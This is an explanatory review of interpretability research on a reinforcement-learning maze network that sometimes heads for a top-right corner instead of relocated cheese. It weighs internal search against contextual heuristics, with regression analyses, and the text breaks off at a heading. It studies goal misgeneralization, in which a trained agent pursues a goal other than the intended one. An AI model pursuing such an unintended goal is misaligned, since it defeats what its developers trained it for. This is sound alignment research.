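# The cheese-seeking maze network: internal search or contextual heuristics?

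## The maze network, its training and the question it is used to test

The maze network is a small artificial neural network that steers a cartoon mouse through mazes towards a piece of cheese. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained it as one of a series to study what learned agents do when conditions differ from those in training. During training, the cheese was always near the top-right corner of the maze. When experimenters later put it elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese, sometimes to the corner and sometimes to neither. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, then examined the network's choices and internal workings to find out how it made those choices. Their results bear on whether a system that competently pursues a goal in unfamiliar conditions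 must contain some kind of search for ways to reach it.

### The mazes

The mazes come from Procgen, a suite of sixteen simple video games that Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* to measure how well learning systems cope with levels they have not met before. A program generates each level from a random seed. For the maze game, it picks a size between 3×3 and 25×25 squares and carves the passages with Kruskal's algorithm, which opens a wall only where this joins two unconnected areas. The resulting maze has no loops or sealed-off parts, so exactly one route without backtracking joins any two squares. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, a post about a different maze-solving network, notes that the task is therefore to find any path at all, since any path is also the shortest. This is still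 not trivial, because the right branch at a fork may first lead away from the cheese, and a mouse that always moved straight towards the cheese would soon get stuck in a dead end.

The mouse starts in the bottom-left corner. At each step it can move one square up, down, left or right, or stay where it is. Reaching the cheese earns a reward of +10 and ends the episode (one attempt at one maze), and nothing else earns any reward. *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive* (2022) gives the time limit as 500 steps.

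At every step the network receives a 64×64-pixel colour image of the whole maze, including the mouse and the cheese. The generator surrounds smaller mazes with solid wall to fill a 25×25 grid, so each square is about two and a half pixels wide. The network has no memory and computes each move from the current image alone. If it plans a route, it must therefore do so within a single pass from image to action, and repeat the process at every step. The lack of memory is not a great handicap, because the image shows the full state of the maze, and Cobbe and colleagues found that networks without memory did about as well on Procgen as networks with it.

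### The network and how it learned

Most of the network consists of convolutional layers, which slide small filters across a grid of numbers. At each position, a filter multiplies the numbers in its window by learned weights and adds up the results. Each sum is called an activation, and the grid of activations that one filter produces is called a channel. A channel works as a coarse map of the image, so an activation at its upper left reflects what is in the upper left of the maze.

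The maze network has fifteen convolutional layers and about 3.5 million weights. Langosco and colleagues took the design from an earlier system, IMPALA, and left out its memory components. The layers form three blocks of five. Each block starts with one convolution and a pooling step that halves the grid's width and height, followed by two pairs of convolutions. The network adds each pair's output to that pair's input. About halfway through the network, in the second block, there are 128 channels of 16×16 activations, or 32,768 numbers. Mini and colleagues made most of their interventions at this point.

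Information spreads slowly through the network because each filter covers only a small window. At the halfway point, a pixel in the top-left corner of the image can have influenced at most a 5×5 patch of any 16×16 channel. The dense layers, in which every output depends on every input, come only after the third block. They turn the whole map into a probability for each action. The network has fifteen outputs because all Procgen games share one set of controls, but in the maze these amount to five distinct actions. A network that takes an observation and returns action probabilities is called a policy network, and its behaviour is called its policy.

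Langosco and colleagues set the weights by reinforcement learning. In this kind of training nobody shows the learner the correct move. It acts, the environment returns rewards, and an algorithm adjusts the weights so that actions which led to more reward become more probable. The algorithm here was proximal policy optimization, or PPO, from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). Next to its action probabilities the network outputs an estimate of the reward still to come. After each batch of play, PPO works out for every action how much better or worse things went than this estimate; call that difference A. If r is the action's new probability divided by its old one, PPO adjusts the weights to increase the average of

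min( r·A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A ),

where "clip" holds r between the two limits and ε was 0.2. Once a good action has become 20% more probable than it was, the formula offers nothing for raising it further in that round, which keeps each update small. Later rewards also count for slightly less, by a factor of 0.999 per step. Cheese after ten steps is worth about 9.9 and cheese after a hundred about 9.05, so there is some pressure towards direct routes, though not much.

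The reward shapes the weights during training, but the network never receives it as input, and the weights stay fixed after training. A mouse that walks past displaced cheese therefore learns nothing from missing it. PPO strengthens whatever computation happened to bring the mouse to the cheese, without prescribing a method of finding a route, so identifying that computation requires examining the trained network.

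Training ran for 200 million steps on 100,000 mazes. Cobbe and colleagues had found that learners on Procgen overfit to small sets of levels and may need as many as 10,000 levels before they do equally well on new ones. The network had ten times that number, so it probably did not simply memorize its mazes. Too little training is also an implausible explanation of its later behaviour. A network that Ulisse Mini trained afresh in the same way levelled off at the maximum average reward. Monte MacDiarmid, a member of the same team who posted as monte m, plotted the original network's success over 10,000 random mazes and found that it always reached the cheese when the cheese lay in the region used in training.

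That region differed from network to network. Langosco and colleagues trained fifteen networks, numbered n = 1 to 15, and for network n the cheese appeared on a random open square among the top-right n×n squares of the maze. Mini and colleagues mainly studied the network with n = 5. With n = 1, the cheese is always in the top-right corner, so a mouse could collect every reward without responding to the cheese. With n = 5, going to the corner brings the mouse most of the way in a large maze, but the cheese may then be a few squares off, down a side passage. In mazes of 5×5 or smaller, the cheese can be on any open square. Training with n = 5 therefore favored learning both to head for the top right and to respond to the cheese.

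### What the mouse does when the cheese is elsewhere

In many mazes the cheese lies on the way to the top-right corner, and the mouse's route says nothing about which of the two it is heading for. The informative mazes are those with a decision square, the square at which the path to the cheese and the path to the corner part. Here is a small example, in which # marks a wall, M the mouse, C the cheese, X the top-right corner and D the decision square:

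```
. . . . . . X
. # . # # # .
. # . # . . .
# # . # # # #
. . D . . # .
. # # # . # .
M . . # . . C
```

The mouse has to pass through D to reach either the corner or the cheese. From D, the path to the corner is eight steps long and starts upward, while the path to the cheese is six steps long and starts to the right. The cheese is in the bottom row, outside the top-right 5×5 squares, so the n = 5 network could not have been trained on a maze of this size with the cheese in this place.

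Mini and colleagues ran the n = 5 network once in each of 10,000 random mazes, then set aside the mazes without a decision square and those with cheese in the top-right 5×5 squares. In the remaining 5,239, the mouse reached the cheese 71.4% of the time, so the common summary of the research, that the mouse "learned to go to the corner", does not fit this network. The summary does fit the first maze experiment that Langosco and colleagues describe, in which the mouse was trained with the cheese always in the corner and then went to the corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. It also fits the companion experiment that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses as its illustration, which involved a different game with a coin instead of cheese.

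Chance can hardly explain this figure. In each of these mazes, the route to the corner diverges from the route to the cheese, so a mouse that walked straight to the corner would have scored zero. The count includes any runs in which the mouse wandered before finding the cheese, so it may somewhat overstate how often the mouse went directly to it. Still, the network usually goes to the cheese, even in places where cheese never appeared during training.

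In some of the other 28.6% of runs, the mouse stops well short of the top-right region, with no cheese nearby. The researchers had expected two goals, cheese and corner, and at first treated these runs as exceptions. They later abandoned the two-goal description as too simple. The mouse's choices are not random, since a few distances measured in the maze partly predict them.

### Goal misgeneralization

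Langosco and colleagues trained these networks to demonstrate what they call goal misgeneralization, in which an agent under new conditions competently pursues a goal other than the one its training was meant to instil. They contrast this with a failure of capability, in which the agent does nothing sensible, as if the mouse walked into walls whenever the cheese moved. Goal misgeneralization can occur even when the reward is correct, as it was in the maze, where only reaching the cheese earned a reward.

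Training with a correct reward may not determine which goal an agent learns. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) made this precise and tested it partly on a similar maze with cheese in the corner. It defines a proxy goal as one that calls for much the same behaviour as the true goal in most training situations and very different behaviour in some new ones. Suppose that the two goals differ on a fraction α of training levels, and that an agent's total reward on any level, suitably scaled, lies between 0 and 1. An agent that always pursues the proxy loses at most 1 on those levels and nothing on the others, so its average score is within α of the best possible. If training accepts any policy within ε of the best, and α is no larger than ε, it can accept the proxy-pursuing policy. The theorem establishes that misgeneralization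 can happen, but it doesn't cover how likely it is, which depends on what is easy for networks to learn.

Langosco and colleagues propose a way to decide when behaviour counts as pursuit of a goal. They compare the probability that a goal-seeker would produce the agent's path, averaged over many possible goals, with the probability that a fixed rule for reacting to immediate surroundings would produce it, averaged over many such rules. When the first is larger on average and the reward is low, the agent has misgeneralized its goal. They tried this on artificial paths in a 20×20 grid. The method assigned a probability of 0.9999 of being goal-directed to paths that led reliably to the goal's old location, and 0.07 to paths that imitated a failure of capability.

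All of this concerns behaviour. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) state in *Goal Misgeneralization* that a model need not represent a goal internally to meet their definition, which also requires that the model be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting. Earlier discussions had tied the problem to mesa-optimization, in which a trained model itself runs an optimization process. Langosco and colleagues reply that goal misgeneralization can occur without mesa-optimization, and that their experiments do not address whether mesa-optimization is present.

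### The question

This leaves two broad accounts of the mouse. The network might perform internal search, generating or comparing possible routes or outcomes and picking one by some criterion. Or it might use contextual heuristics, which are learned influences on its decisions whose strength depends on the circumstances. Proponents of shard theory call these influences "shards". The question is whether competent goal pursuit in unfamiliar conditions requires internal search or whether contextual heuristics can produce it.

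If an agent competently pursues a goal off-distribution (under conditions that did not occur in training), that behaviour alone shows that it searches only if heuristics could not produce the same behaviour. Such behaviour is not rare, even in small networks. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 convolutional agents to walk to objects of particular colours and shapes in 8×8 mazes, then offered them pairs of objects in combinations that training had not covered. For each agent, they used three quarters of the pairs to fit a single score to every object. In 89.7% of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often. The training objective did not require such orderly preferences. These results do not show how the agents produced them internally, which is the kind of question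 that the cheese network allows researchers to examine.

That network's tests differ from its training only in where the cheese is placed. The mazes come from the same generator, with the same range of sizes, the same kinds of passages and the same starting corner. Individual layouts are new, but training on 100,000 mazes prepared the network for new layouts. Moving the cheese can also draw the mouse into parts of large mazes that a well-trained mouse had little reason to enter, but the tests still mostly probe how the network's choice of destination carries over to new conditions, and much less its skill at finding the way. If heuristics turn out to explain the mouse's behavior, they will have done so in mazes of the kind it was trained to navigate. An agent that had to reach its goal in an environment with different rules would be harder to explain this way.

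## What search and contextual heuristics would each predict

An experiment can distinguish search from heuristics only if the two predict different mouse behavior or different responses to edits to the network. Deriving those predictions requires a definition of search, and the maze network could count as an optimizer under one well-known definition but not under another.

### Optimization as an inner process and as an outcome

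*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective function, and that explicitly represents that objective. The definition depends on the algorithm the system runs. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because it runs no such algorithm; the person who designed it did the searching. Similarly, a maze network could take the mouse to the cheese every time without being an optimizer, if PPO did all the searching during training and the network learned only a set of well-tuned rules.

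Hubinger and colleagues also distinguish the objective that a system's search uses from the objective that an observer would infer from its behaviour. An observer can infer an objective for any system, even a bottle cap, whose objective could be to behave like a bottle cap. Fitting an objective to the mouse's choices therefore shows little unless the objective is simple and predicts new choices. They worry about learned optimizers because they assume that search gives a system enough structure to pursue coherent objectives. In a footnote they call this assumption reasonable, but say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for coherent objectives. The maze network bears on whether search is necessary.

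Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move from any of a broad set of starting states towards a much smaller set of target states, even when something disturbs it on the way. A ball in a valley qualifies, and so does a team of builders who put back walls that someone removed. In the maze, the system is the network, the mouse and the maze together. If an experimenter moves the mouse to another square and it still heads for the same destination, the system meets Flint's definition, whatever goes on inside the network. Flint says that a feed-forward network that identifies faces is not an optimizing system. The maze network is also feed-forward, but each of its moves changes the next image it receives, so it can correct for a disturbance over several steps.

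Flint adds a property called retargetability, which a system has if a microscopic change can give it a different target. Changing a few memory registers can send a robot to a new place, but no such change will make a ball roll to a different spot in the valley. Editing the maze network's activations tests this property directly, but it gives weaker evidence about whether the network uses search, because a simple rule such as "go towards wherever this marker is" would also be easy to retarget.

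### What shard theory claims

Shard theory is a proposal about how reinforcement learning shapes both people and neural networks. When a reward arrives, training strengthens the computations that helped choose the recent actions. Because those computations were responding to the circumstances at the time, they should influence decisions most in similar circumstances and less elsewhere. After long training, an agent would have several such influences, or shards, and its behaviour would depend on which ones the situation activates. The podcast AXRP (2023) contrasted this picture with an AI that coherently optimizes one utility function when introducing an interview with Quintin Pope, a leading researcher on the theory.

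During training, the n = 5 network got its rewards by turning towards cheese that was close to the mouse and to the top-right corner. In large mazes, the square where the paths to the cheese and the corner split was nearly always inside the 5×5 training region. Shard theory therefore predicts that the pull of the cheese depends on its distance from both the mouse and the corner. For most of the journey, though, heading up and to the right led to reward wherever in the region the cheese was, which should have produced a separate pull towards the top right. When an experimenter moves the cheese far from the corner, the two pulls point in different directions and the mouse follows the stronger one.

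Shard theory is testable because it uses an agent's past rewards to predict which contexts should matter. Without such predictions, a theory that explains behaviour by context could fit almost anything after the fact. Alex Turner, a proponent of shard theory who supervised the study by Mini and colleagues, holds that an agent made of shards can still choose actions by modelling their results. But he doubts that agents run one procedure that optimizes the same objective in every situation.

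### Finding a route and choosing a destination

"Search" can mean finding a route or choosing a destination. Route-finding means working out how to reach a given square through the maze. Choosing a destination by search means scoring the cheese, the corner and any other candidates by one fixed objective and picking the best. A network could be good at route-finding while contextual influences determine where it goes. It could also choose a destination by a fixed objective and then reach it with a crude rule, such as following the wall on one side, which always works in a maze without loops. The mouse's success in reaching cheese through winding passages is therefore evidence about route-finding, but only weak evidence about how the network chooses a destination.

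For the choice of destination, a simple fixed objective makes sharp predictions. Suppose that the cheese is worth V_c to the mouse and the corner V_k, that the path distances to them are d_c and d_k, and that each further step multiplies the value by a factor γ slightly below 1. The mouse then prefers the cheese when γ^(d_c)·V_c is greater than γ^(d_k)·V_k, or equivalently when

d_c − d_k < ln(V_c / V_k) / ln(1/γ).

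The right-hand side is a constant. Straight-line distances do not appear, so two mazes with the same path distances should lead to the same choice, whatever the straight-line distance to the cheese.

The formula also implies that the mouse's preference never reverses along the way. In the small maze shown earlier, the cheese is ten steps from the start and the corner is twelve, a difference of −2. Each step towards the decision square shortens both paths by one, so the difference stays the same. At the decision square, the distances are six and eight. Once the mouse turns towards the cheese, each step brings the cheese one step closer and takes the corner one step further away, so the preference grows. A pull that depends on straight-line distance may fade on the way, because a corridor may lead away from the cheese before it turns back, so the preference could reverse.

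These predictions apply only to a simple objective. An objective whose values depend on the layout of each maze could reproduce any pattern of choices, but like the bottle cap's objective, it would describe behavior without being evidence of internal search.

### Finding a route by local steps

Route-finding may sound like a task that requires trying out routes one at a time. It does not. Dead-end filling blocks every open square that has only one open neighbour, except the squares of the mouse and the cheese, and repeats this until nothing changes. In the grid below, the number on a square is the round in which it fills, and "o" marks the squares that stay open:

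```
 3  4  9  8  7  6  5
 2  # 10  #  #  #  4
 1  # 11  #  1  2  3
 #  # 12  #  #  #  #
 o  o  o  o  o  #  1
 o  #  #  #  o  #  2
 M  2  1  #  o  o  C
```

After twelve rounds, only the route from mouse to cheese remains. The process takes that long because the branch to the corner shrinks from its far end back to the fork, which still has two exits until the twelfth round.

Another method sends a signal out from the cheese. In every round the signal spreads to all open squares next to those it has already reached. Here the numbers give the round of arrival:

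```
12 11 10 11 12 13 14
13  #  9  #  #  # 15
14  #  8  # 18 17 16
 #  #  7  #  #  #  #
 8  7  6  5  4  #  2
 9  #  #  #  3  #  1
10 11 12  #  2  1  0
```

The mouse is at the bottom left, on the square numbered 10. It only has to keep stepping to the neighbouring square with the lowest number, which takes it up at first and then right at the fork.

A convolution can carry out either method, because each round uses only a square and its neighbours. Let s(u) be 1 if the signal has reached square u and 0 otherwise, and let w(u) be 1 if u is a wall. One round of spreading is

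x(u) = s(u) + (sum of s over the four neighbours of u) − 5·w(u),

new s(u) = ReLU(x(u)) − ReLU(x(u) − 1).

ReLU, a standard operation between the layers of a network, replaces negative numbers with zero. On a wall, x is never above zero, so the signal stays out. On an open square the result becomes 1 as soon as the signal has reached the square or a neighbour. For dead-end filling, let o(u) be 1 on open squares and k(u) be 1 on the squares of the mouse and the cheese. The same pair of ReLUs then works with

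x(u) = 4·o(u) + (sum of o over the four neighbours of u) + k(u) − 5.

Earle, Togelius and colleagues (2023) wrote such a network by hand in *Pathfinding Neural Cellular Automata*. Their network spreads a signal from both ends of the route, which halves the number of rounds. It also counts how long each square has been active and uses those counts to trace the path back from the meeting point.

Training can produce a similar method. *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* (Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues, 2024) studies a network that learned to draw the solutions of 9×9 mazes. The network is recurrent, meaning it applies the same layers repeatedly. On 143,000 mazes of various sizes, some with loops, its output matched that of dead-end filling 98.8% of the time. Like dead-end filling, which cannot remove loops, the network left loops in its drawings.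 But the two differed when the start had more than one open neighbour, which never happened in training. The network's accuracy on 9×9 mazes then fell from 100% to 72%, although dead-end filling would have solved those mazes.

Whether such a method counts as search depends on how strictly one defines the word, and Hubinger and colleagues say that no general and precise definition of an optimizer exists. A spreading signal is a form of breadth-first search, an algorithm that explores outward from a starting point. But it does not score alternative routes, and in a maze without loops there is only one route to find. It also does not rank destinations, because something else must set its starting point. Evidence of a spreading signal in the maze network would show that the network works out routes, but not whether a fixed objective determines the destination.

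### What this network can compute

A network of fixed depth can run only so many rounds. The maze network uses the IMPALA design, in which each convolution has 3×3 filters and each pooling step takes the largest value in a 3×3 window, with neighbouring windows two positions apart. From this one can work out how much of the image can influence a single activation, an area called its receptive field:

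| After this stage | Pixels between neighbouring activations | Width of receptive field in pixels |
|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 1 | 3 |
| First pooling | 2 | 5 |
| Four more convolutions (end of first block) | 2 | 21 |
| First convolution of second block | 2 | 25 |
| Second pooling | 4 | 29 |
| First pair of convolutions after it (the middle layer) | 4 | 45 |
| End of second block | 4 | 61 |
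| End of third block | 8 | 141 |

Every convolution widens the field by twice the current spacing, so it grows faster after each pooling step. At the middle layer, the field is at most 45 of the image's 64 pixels wide, or between 17 and 18 maze squares.

In a large maze, no activation at the middle layer can depend on both the mouse and the cheese if they are more than about 17 squares apart horizontally or vertically. A single activation's receptive field first covers the whole image in the third block, and by then the network works on an 8×8 grid where each position corresponds to roughly 3×3 maze squares.

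If the signal advanced one square per convolution, the network's fifteen convolutions would carry it fifteen squares, or cover a route of about thirty with signals from both ends. Routes can be far longer than that, so the literal algorithm does not fit in the network. In a 25×25 maze, the route from the mouse's starting corner to the top-right corner takes at least 48 steps. The maze has 337 open squares (169 that the generator starts from, spaced two apart, and the 168 openings that join them), so a route that wound through all of them would take 336 steps.

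Yet by the end of training the network reached the cheese in nearly every episode, in mazes of up to 25×25 squares. It must usually favour the right branch from the start, because it would tend to repeat a wrong turn. It has no memory, so it receives the same image and gives the same probabilities each time the mouse returns to a fork.

A reader suggested a way to do this with fewer layers in reply to *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results*, a forecasting questionnaire that Turner posted as TurnTrout before the results came out. The network could divide the maze into small patches, record which openings at each patch's edge connect to one another, and repeatedly merge neighbouring patches. If patches double in width at each merger, five mergers cover a width of 25 squares. The reader noted that a network would need many channels to store the connections. A method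 that takes less computation would be to recognize short dead ends, avoid them, and otherwise head up and to the right. It would fail in mazes where a long branch leads towards the corner and stops short of it.

Turner thinks that deep convolutional networks are poorly suited to search. When a commenter asked whether a larger network with more training might learn a path-finding algorithm such as Dijkstra's, he replied that this was basically ruled out without a considerable change of architecture. Other experiments support a weaker version of this claim. Earle and colleagues trained stacks of 64 convolutional layers, each with its own weights, to find shortest paths. With 96 channels per layer, accuracy was 96% on new 16×16 mazes and 82% on 32×32 mazes, so convolutional networks can learn the task without reusing layers. But training was unreliable. With 128 channels, accuracy on 16×16 mazes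 averaged only 78% and varied widely between runs. These stacks were also more than four times as deep as the maze network, and they received the maze as input again at every layer.

Schwarzschild, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *The Uncanny Similarity of Recurrence and Depth*, trained networks of 8 to 44 layers to mark the solutions of mazes between 9×9 and 13×13. Deeper networks generally did better, and at any given depth larger mazes were harder. Recurrent networks did about as well as ordinary ones of equal depth when trained and tested on the same size. In *Can You Learn an Algorithm?* (2021), recurrent networks did better than ordinary ones when the test mazes were larger than the training mazes, and improved further with extra rounds. The cheese-seeking network has an easier job in one respect, since it outputs only the next move and not the whole path. On balance, its fifteen layers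 make a step-by-step search across a large maze implausible, but it could still search over short distances or in some compressed form.

Fitting into the network is not enough; training must also favour search over the alternatives. Hubinger and colleagues offer a toy model of this. An environment has N kinds of situation, each needing a completely different policy. Training can spend a total of P units of optimization, and producing a system that does x units of searching for itself costs f(x) of them. Training spreads the rest over all N situations, so each one benefits from

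(P − f(x))/N + x.

If each increase in search takes more training than the last, this is greatest where f′(x) = N, so more varied environments justify more internal search. For a set of 100,000 mazes, N is effectively much smaller than 100,000, because "up and to the right, avoiding short dead ends" helps in nearly all of them. Hubinger and colleagues also expect search to be more likely in systems that can store intermediate results, and less likely where computing time is short. The maze network has no memory and a single pass of fixed length, which both count against search. Simplicity favors search, since they point out that a general method for solving mazes is shorter to describe than a list of every turn in a long maze.

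### Predictions that could separate the two

The table compares a network that uses one simple objective to pick its destination, and can find routes there, with a network that relies on contextual heuristics.

| Question | One fixed objective | Contextual heuristics |
|---|---|---|
| Which distances affect the choice at a decision square? | Path distances only | Straight-line distances too, if closeness of that kind went with past rewards |
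| Does it matter how near the cheese is to the top-right corner? | Only through path distances | Yes, since all cheese in training was near that corner |
| Do priorities stay fixed along a route? | Yes | They may shift as the mouse moves |
| What if an edit hides the cheese from the later layers? | The mouse heads for its next-best destination | The pull towards the top right takes over |
| What if an edit makes the cheese appear to be elsewhere? | The mouse weighs the new location by the same rule of path distances | The edit works best near the mouse and near the top right |

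Hiding the cheese does little to distinguish internal search from contextual heuristics, because both predict that the mouse will go to the corner. Such an edit can show that part of the network carries information about the cheese, but the network would need that information to pursue a fixed objective as much as to follow a heuristic.

An effect of path distance is also ambiguous, because the network samples each move from the probabilities it computes, and a longer route gives it more chances to stray. If the mouse takes the right step 98% of the time, it walks straight to cheese ten steps away in 82% of attempts and to cheese forty steps away in 45%, even though its preference is the same. Answering Turner's questionnaire, one reader gave a 40% probability that the whole effect of path distance was an artefact of this kind. Measuring the probability of the first step at the decision square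 avoids the problem.

Straight-line distance is a better test, but the receptive fields give it a weakness. A network might give the cheese the same weight everywhere but process it less well when it is far from the mouse in the image. Its choices would then depend on straight-line distance because of limited perception, not because its goal changed. Reversals partway along a route have the same problem if the cheese drops out of effective range. An effect of the cheese's distance from the corner is harder to explain this way, because how well the network processes the cheese does not obviously depend on where the corner is.

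### Forecasts made before the results

The questionnaire asked readers to divide 100% among three descriptions of the network: a single objective that it plans over in some reasonable sense, several goals that context activates, and something weirder than both. It also asked how likely it was that one could change what the agent was aiming for without harming its general ability to solve mazes, which amounts to asking whether choice of destination and route-finding are separate inside the network. Four readers gave these answers:

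| Reader's guess at the method | Single objective | Several contextual goals | Something weirder | Aims separable from maze-solving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signals diffusing from cheese and mouse, plus rules such as "top right first" | 0.5% | "depends on your definition" | 99% | about 12% |
| Filters that push the mouse away from the bottom left and pull it to the top right | 10% | 60% | 30% | 30% |
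| A direct path to the top right, with a detour for cheese close to it | 10% | 20% | 70% | 60% |
| Working backwards from the cheese (a later reply) | 80% | 15% | 5% | 80% |

The reader who gave 99% to "something weirder" described a mouse that goes to the cheese if the cheese is within some distance, and otherwise follows rules that lead to the top right. Many people would call that a set of contextual goals, so the answer reflects a dislike of the label as well as an expectation about the network. The same may be true of the other answers. Four volunteers are too few to show what experts believed. But before seeing any results, three of them thought the network was unlikely to plan toward a single objective, so later evidence against such planning would not have surprised them.

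Other forecasts were easier to check. One reader, who said they had discussed the results with the team, predicted that straight-line distance to the cheese would matter, that path distance would not, and that the attraction would fall off sharply beyond about five squares. Another predicted that the mouse would take the shortest path to the cheese in very small mazes but go to the top-right region first in very large ones.

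## How the mouse chooses between the cheese and the corner

Before measuring anything, Mini and colleagues watched recordings of the mouse and tried to guess where it would go. The mouse seemed more likely to go for the cheese when the decision square was close to the cheese or to the top-right corner, and when the cheese was close to that corner. Shard theory had led them to expect this, so they needed a test that did not depend on their impressions.

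### Predicting the outcome from distances

For each of the 5,239 test mazes described earlier, the analysis included eleven features that might predict whether the mouse reached the cheese. Ten were distances between five pairs of landmarks, each measured both along the path and in a straight line. The eleventh was the cheese's distance from the bottom-left corner of the 25×25 grid, a rough measure of where the cheese appears in the image.

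Logistic regression turns such features into a probability. It multiplies each feature by a coefficient, adds the products to a constant (the intercept) and converts the total z into the probability 1/(1 + e^(−z)), so a total of zero means 50%. The researchers fitted the coefficients to make the observed outcomes probable while penalizing large coefficients, which pushes those of unhelpful features to zero. They fitted the model on a random 80% of the mazes, tested its predictions on the other 20%, and averaged the results over repeated splits.

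Always guessing "cheese" is right in 71.4% of the mazes. Six features beat this baseline when Mini and colleagues used them one at a time:

| Feature | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Straight-line distance, cheese to top-right 5×5 region | 77.5% |
| Straight-line distance, cheese to top-right square | 77.3% |
| Straight-line distance, cheese to decision square | 76.1% |
| Path distance, cheese to decision square | 75.4% |
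| Path distance, cheese to top-right 5×5 region | 73.5% |
| Path distance, cheese to top-right square | 73.2% |

In all six cases, a greater distance made success less likely. For each pair of landmarks, straight-line distance predicted success better than path distance, which would be unexpected if the mouse only counted steps. The distances from the decision square to the corner did not help predict success on their own. The position of the cheese in the image did not help either, which suggests that its place within the maze matters more. But the measure of position used here is crude, since it gives the same value to cheese in the top-left and bottom-right corners of the grid.

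The main analysis uses three features whose effects stayed stable across many regressions. Together they predict the outcome with 82.4% accuracy:

| Feature | Coefficient | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|
| Straight-line distance, cheese to top-right square | −1.405 | 75.9% |
| Path distance, decision square to cheese | −0.577 | 81.9% |
| Straight-line distance, decision square to cheese | −0.516 | 81.7% |

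The intercept is 1.355. This accuracy would mean about 920 wrong predictions on 5,239 mazes, compared with about 1,500 for always guessing "cheese". Some errors are unavoidable, because the network picks its moves at random according to the probabilities it computes, and the researchers ran each maze only once.

The coefficients cannot refer to distances in squares. The cheese in these mazes is at least five squares from the corner, so z would never exceed 1.355 − 5 × 1.405 = −5.67, and the model would give the mouse less than a 1% chance of reaching the cheese in every maze. The researchers must have rescaled the features, most likely by standardizing them, that is, subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation (a measure of typical spread). If the standardized features roughly follow a bell curve, the coefficients imply an overall success rate of about 71%, which matches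 the mouse's actual rate.

In a maze that is average in all three respects, z is 1.355 and the predicted chance of reaching the cheese is 79%. If the cheese is one standard deviation farther from the corner and nothing else changes, z falls to −0.05 and the chance falls to 49%. Increasing only the path distance to the cheese by one standard deviation lowers the chance only to 69%. However, the two distances from the decision square to the cheese usually grow together, and increasing both by one standard deviation lowers the chance to 57%.

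Mini and colleagues found that a few features of the maze predict the network's behavior, and they infer that it pursues different goals in different contexts. Predictability alone doesn't support this, because a mouse with one fixed objective would also be predictable. The inference depends on which features are predictive, and the statistical evidence for that has some weaknesses.

### How far to trust the regression

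The two distances from the decision square to the cheese have a correlation of 0.886, so their effects are hard to separate in the regression. The usual measure of this problem is the variance inflation factor, 1/(1 − R²), where R² is the share of a feature's variation that the other features predict. The factor is about 4.65 for these two distances, and the researchers treat values above 4 as a warning. At 4.65, the uncertainty about each coefficient is about 2.2 times as wide as it would be without the correlation. The distance between the cheese and the corner has the strongest effect and is the least affected by this problem, with a factor of only 1.05.

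The last column of the table shows the same thing. Accuracy drops by 6.5 percentage points when the cheese's distance to the corner is removed, but by at most 0.7 points, or about 37 of the 5,239 mazes, when either of the other two features is removed alone, because those two carry mostly the same information. When the researchers repeated the analysis on a second batch of 10,000 mazes, most results held, but removing the straight-line distance between the decision square and the cheese did not reduce accuracy.

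That feature is therefore the weakest of the three. It is also the only one whose coefficient was ever zero or positive in networks trained with other cheese regions. This is awkward for shard theory, because its proponents had most wanted to find this effect. According to Mini and colleagues, testing for it was the only behavioural experiment Turner proposed before the project began. He later wished he had not made it a headline result. The main text of the 2023 paper still describes the pursuit of cheese as "perceptually activated" by visual closeness, though the claim is more cautious in the appendix.

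The researchers put more weight on the signs of the coefficients than on their sizes. They ran regressions on 200 random subsets of features to see which signs were stable, and their two accounts of the result differ. In the paper, Mini and colleagues write that none of the three main features ever changed sign. In an earlier reply to a reader, the team reported a few sign changes for the distance between the cheese and the corner. A few would be no cause for alarm. The features included the distance from the cheese to the corner square and its distance to the 5×5 corner region, which are near-duplicates with inflation factors of about 108. When both are in a regression, one can take a large negative coefficient and the other a small positive one without any change in what the mouse does. (The paper's table for the regression on all six predictive features also prints a positive coefficient,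 0.523, for the straight-line distance to the cheese. This must be a misprint, since the text lists that feature among those that never changed sign.)

The team's first analysis included a fourth feature, the straight-line distance from the decision square to the 5×5 corner region. Its coefficient was +1.326, so the farther the mouse was from the corner when it had to choose, the more likely it was to get the cheese. The researchers had expected the opposite and said they were confused. A reader warned them that correlated features can produce misleading signs. In their later analysis, the researchers dismissed the effect as a statistical artifact, arguing that a feature whose sign flips when others are added to the regression probably has no real influence.

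This rule may be too strict. Another reader argued that least effort predicts the positive sign, because a distant corner makes the cheese more attractive by comparison. The discounting formula given earlier implies the same, since it compares the path distance to the cheese, d_c, with the path distance to the corner, d_k. A related feature, the length of the path from the cheese to the corner, shows how a real effect could change sign. In a maze without loops, this path runs through the decision square, so its length is d_c + d_k. On its own, a long path is associated with failure, partly because the cheese is then often far away. But if d_c stays the same, a longer path means a larger d_k, and a discounting agent should choose the cheese more often. In the regression on all six predictive features, the coefficient of this path length is positive, at +1.142, and adding the feature to the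 main three raises accuracy from 82.4% to 84.1%.

But when the researchers also added the straight-line distance from the decision square to the corner region, the coefficient of the path from cheese to corner fell to 0.038. If the mouse takes the corner's distance into account, it seems to use something closer to straight-line distance than to the number of steps. The artifact may therefore be a real influence, but an explanation based on path distances alone would still be inadequate.

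The eleven features don't include the size of the maze. Large distances are possible only in large mazes, so part of the effect the regression attributes to distance may come from size. Logistic regression also assumes that each extra unit of distance changes z by the same amount. MacDiarmid's plot of success against the position of the cheese shows a clear nonlinear relationship, but he pointed out that it gives no direct evidence of cause. Editing a maze and watching what changes gives better evidence of cause.

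### Edited mazes

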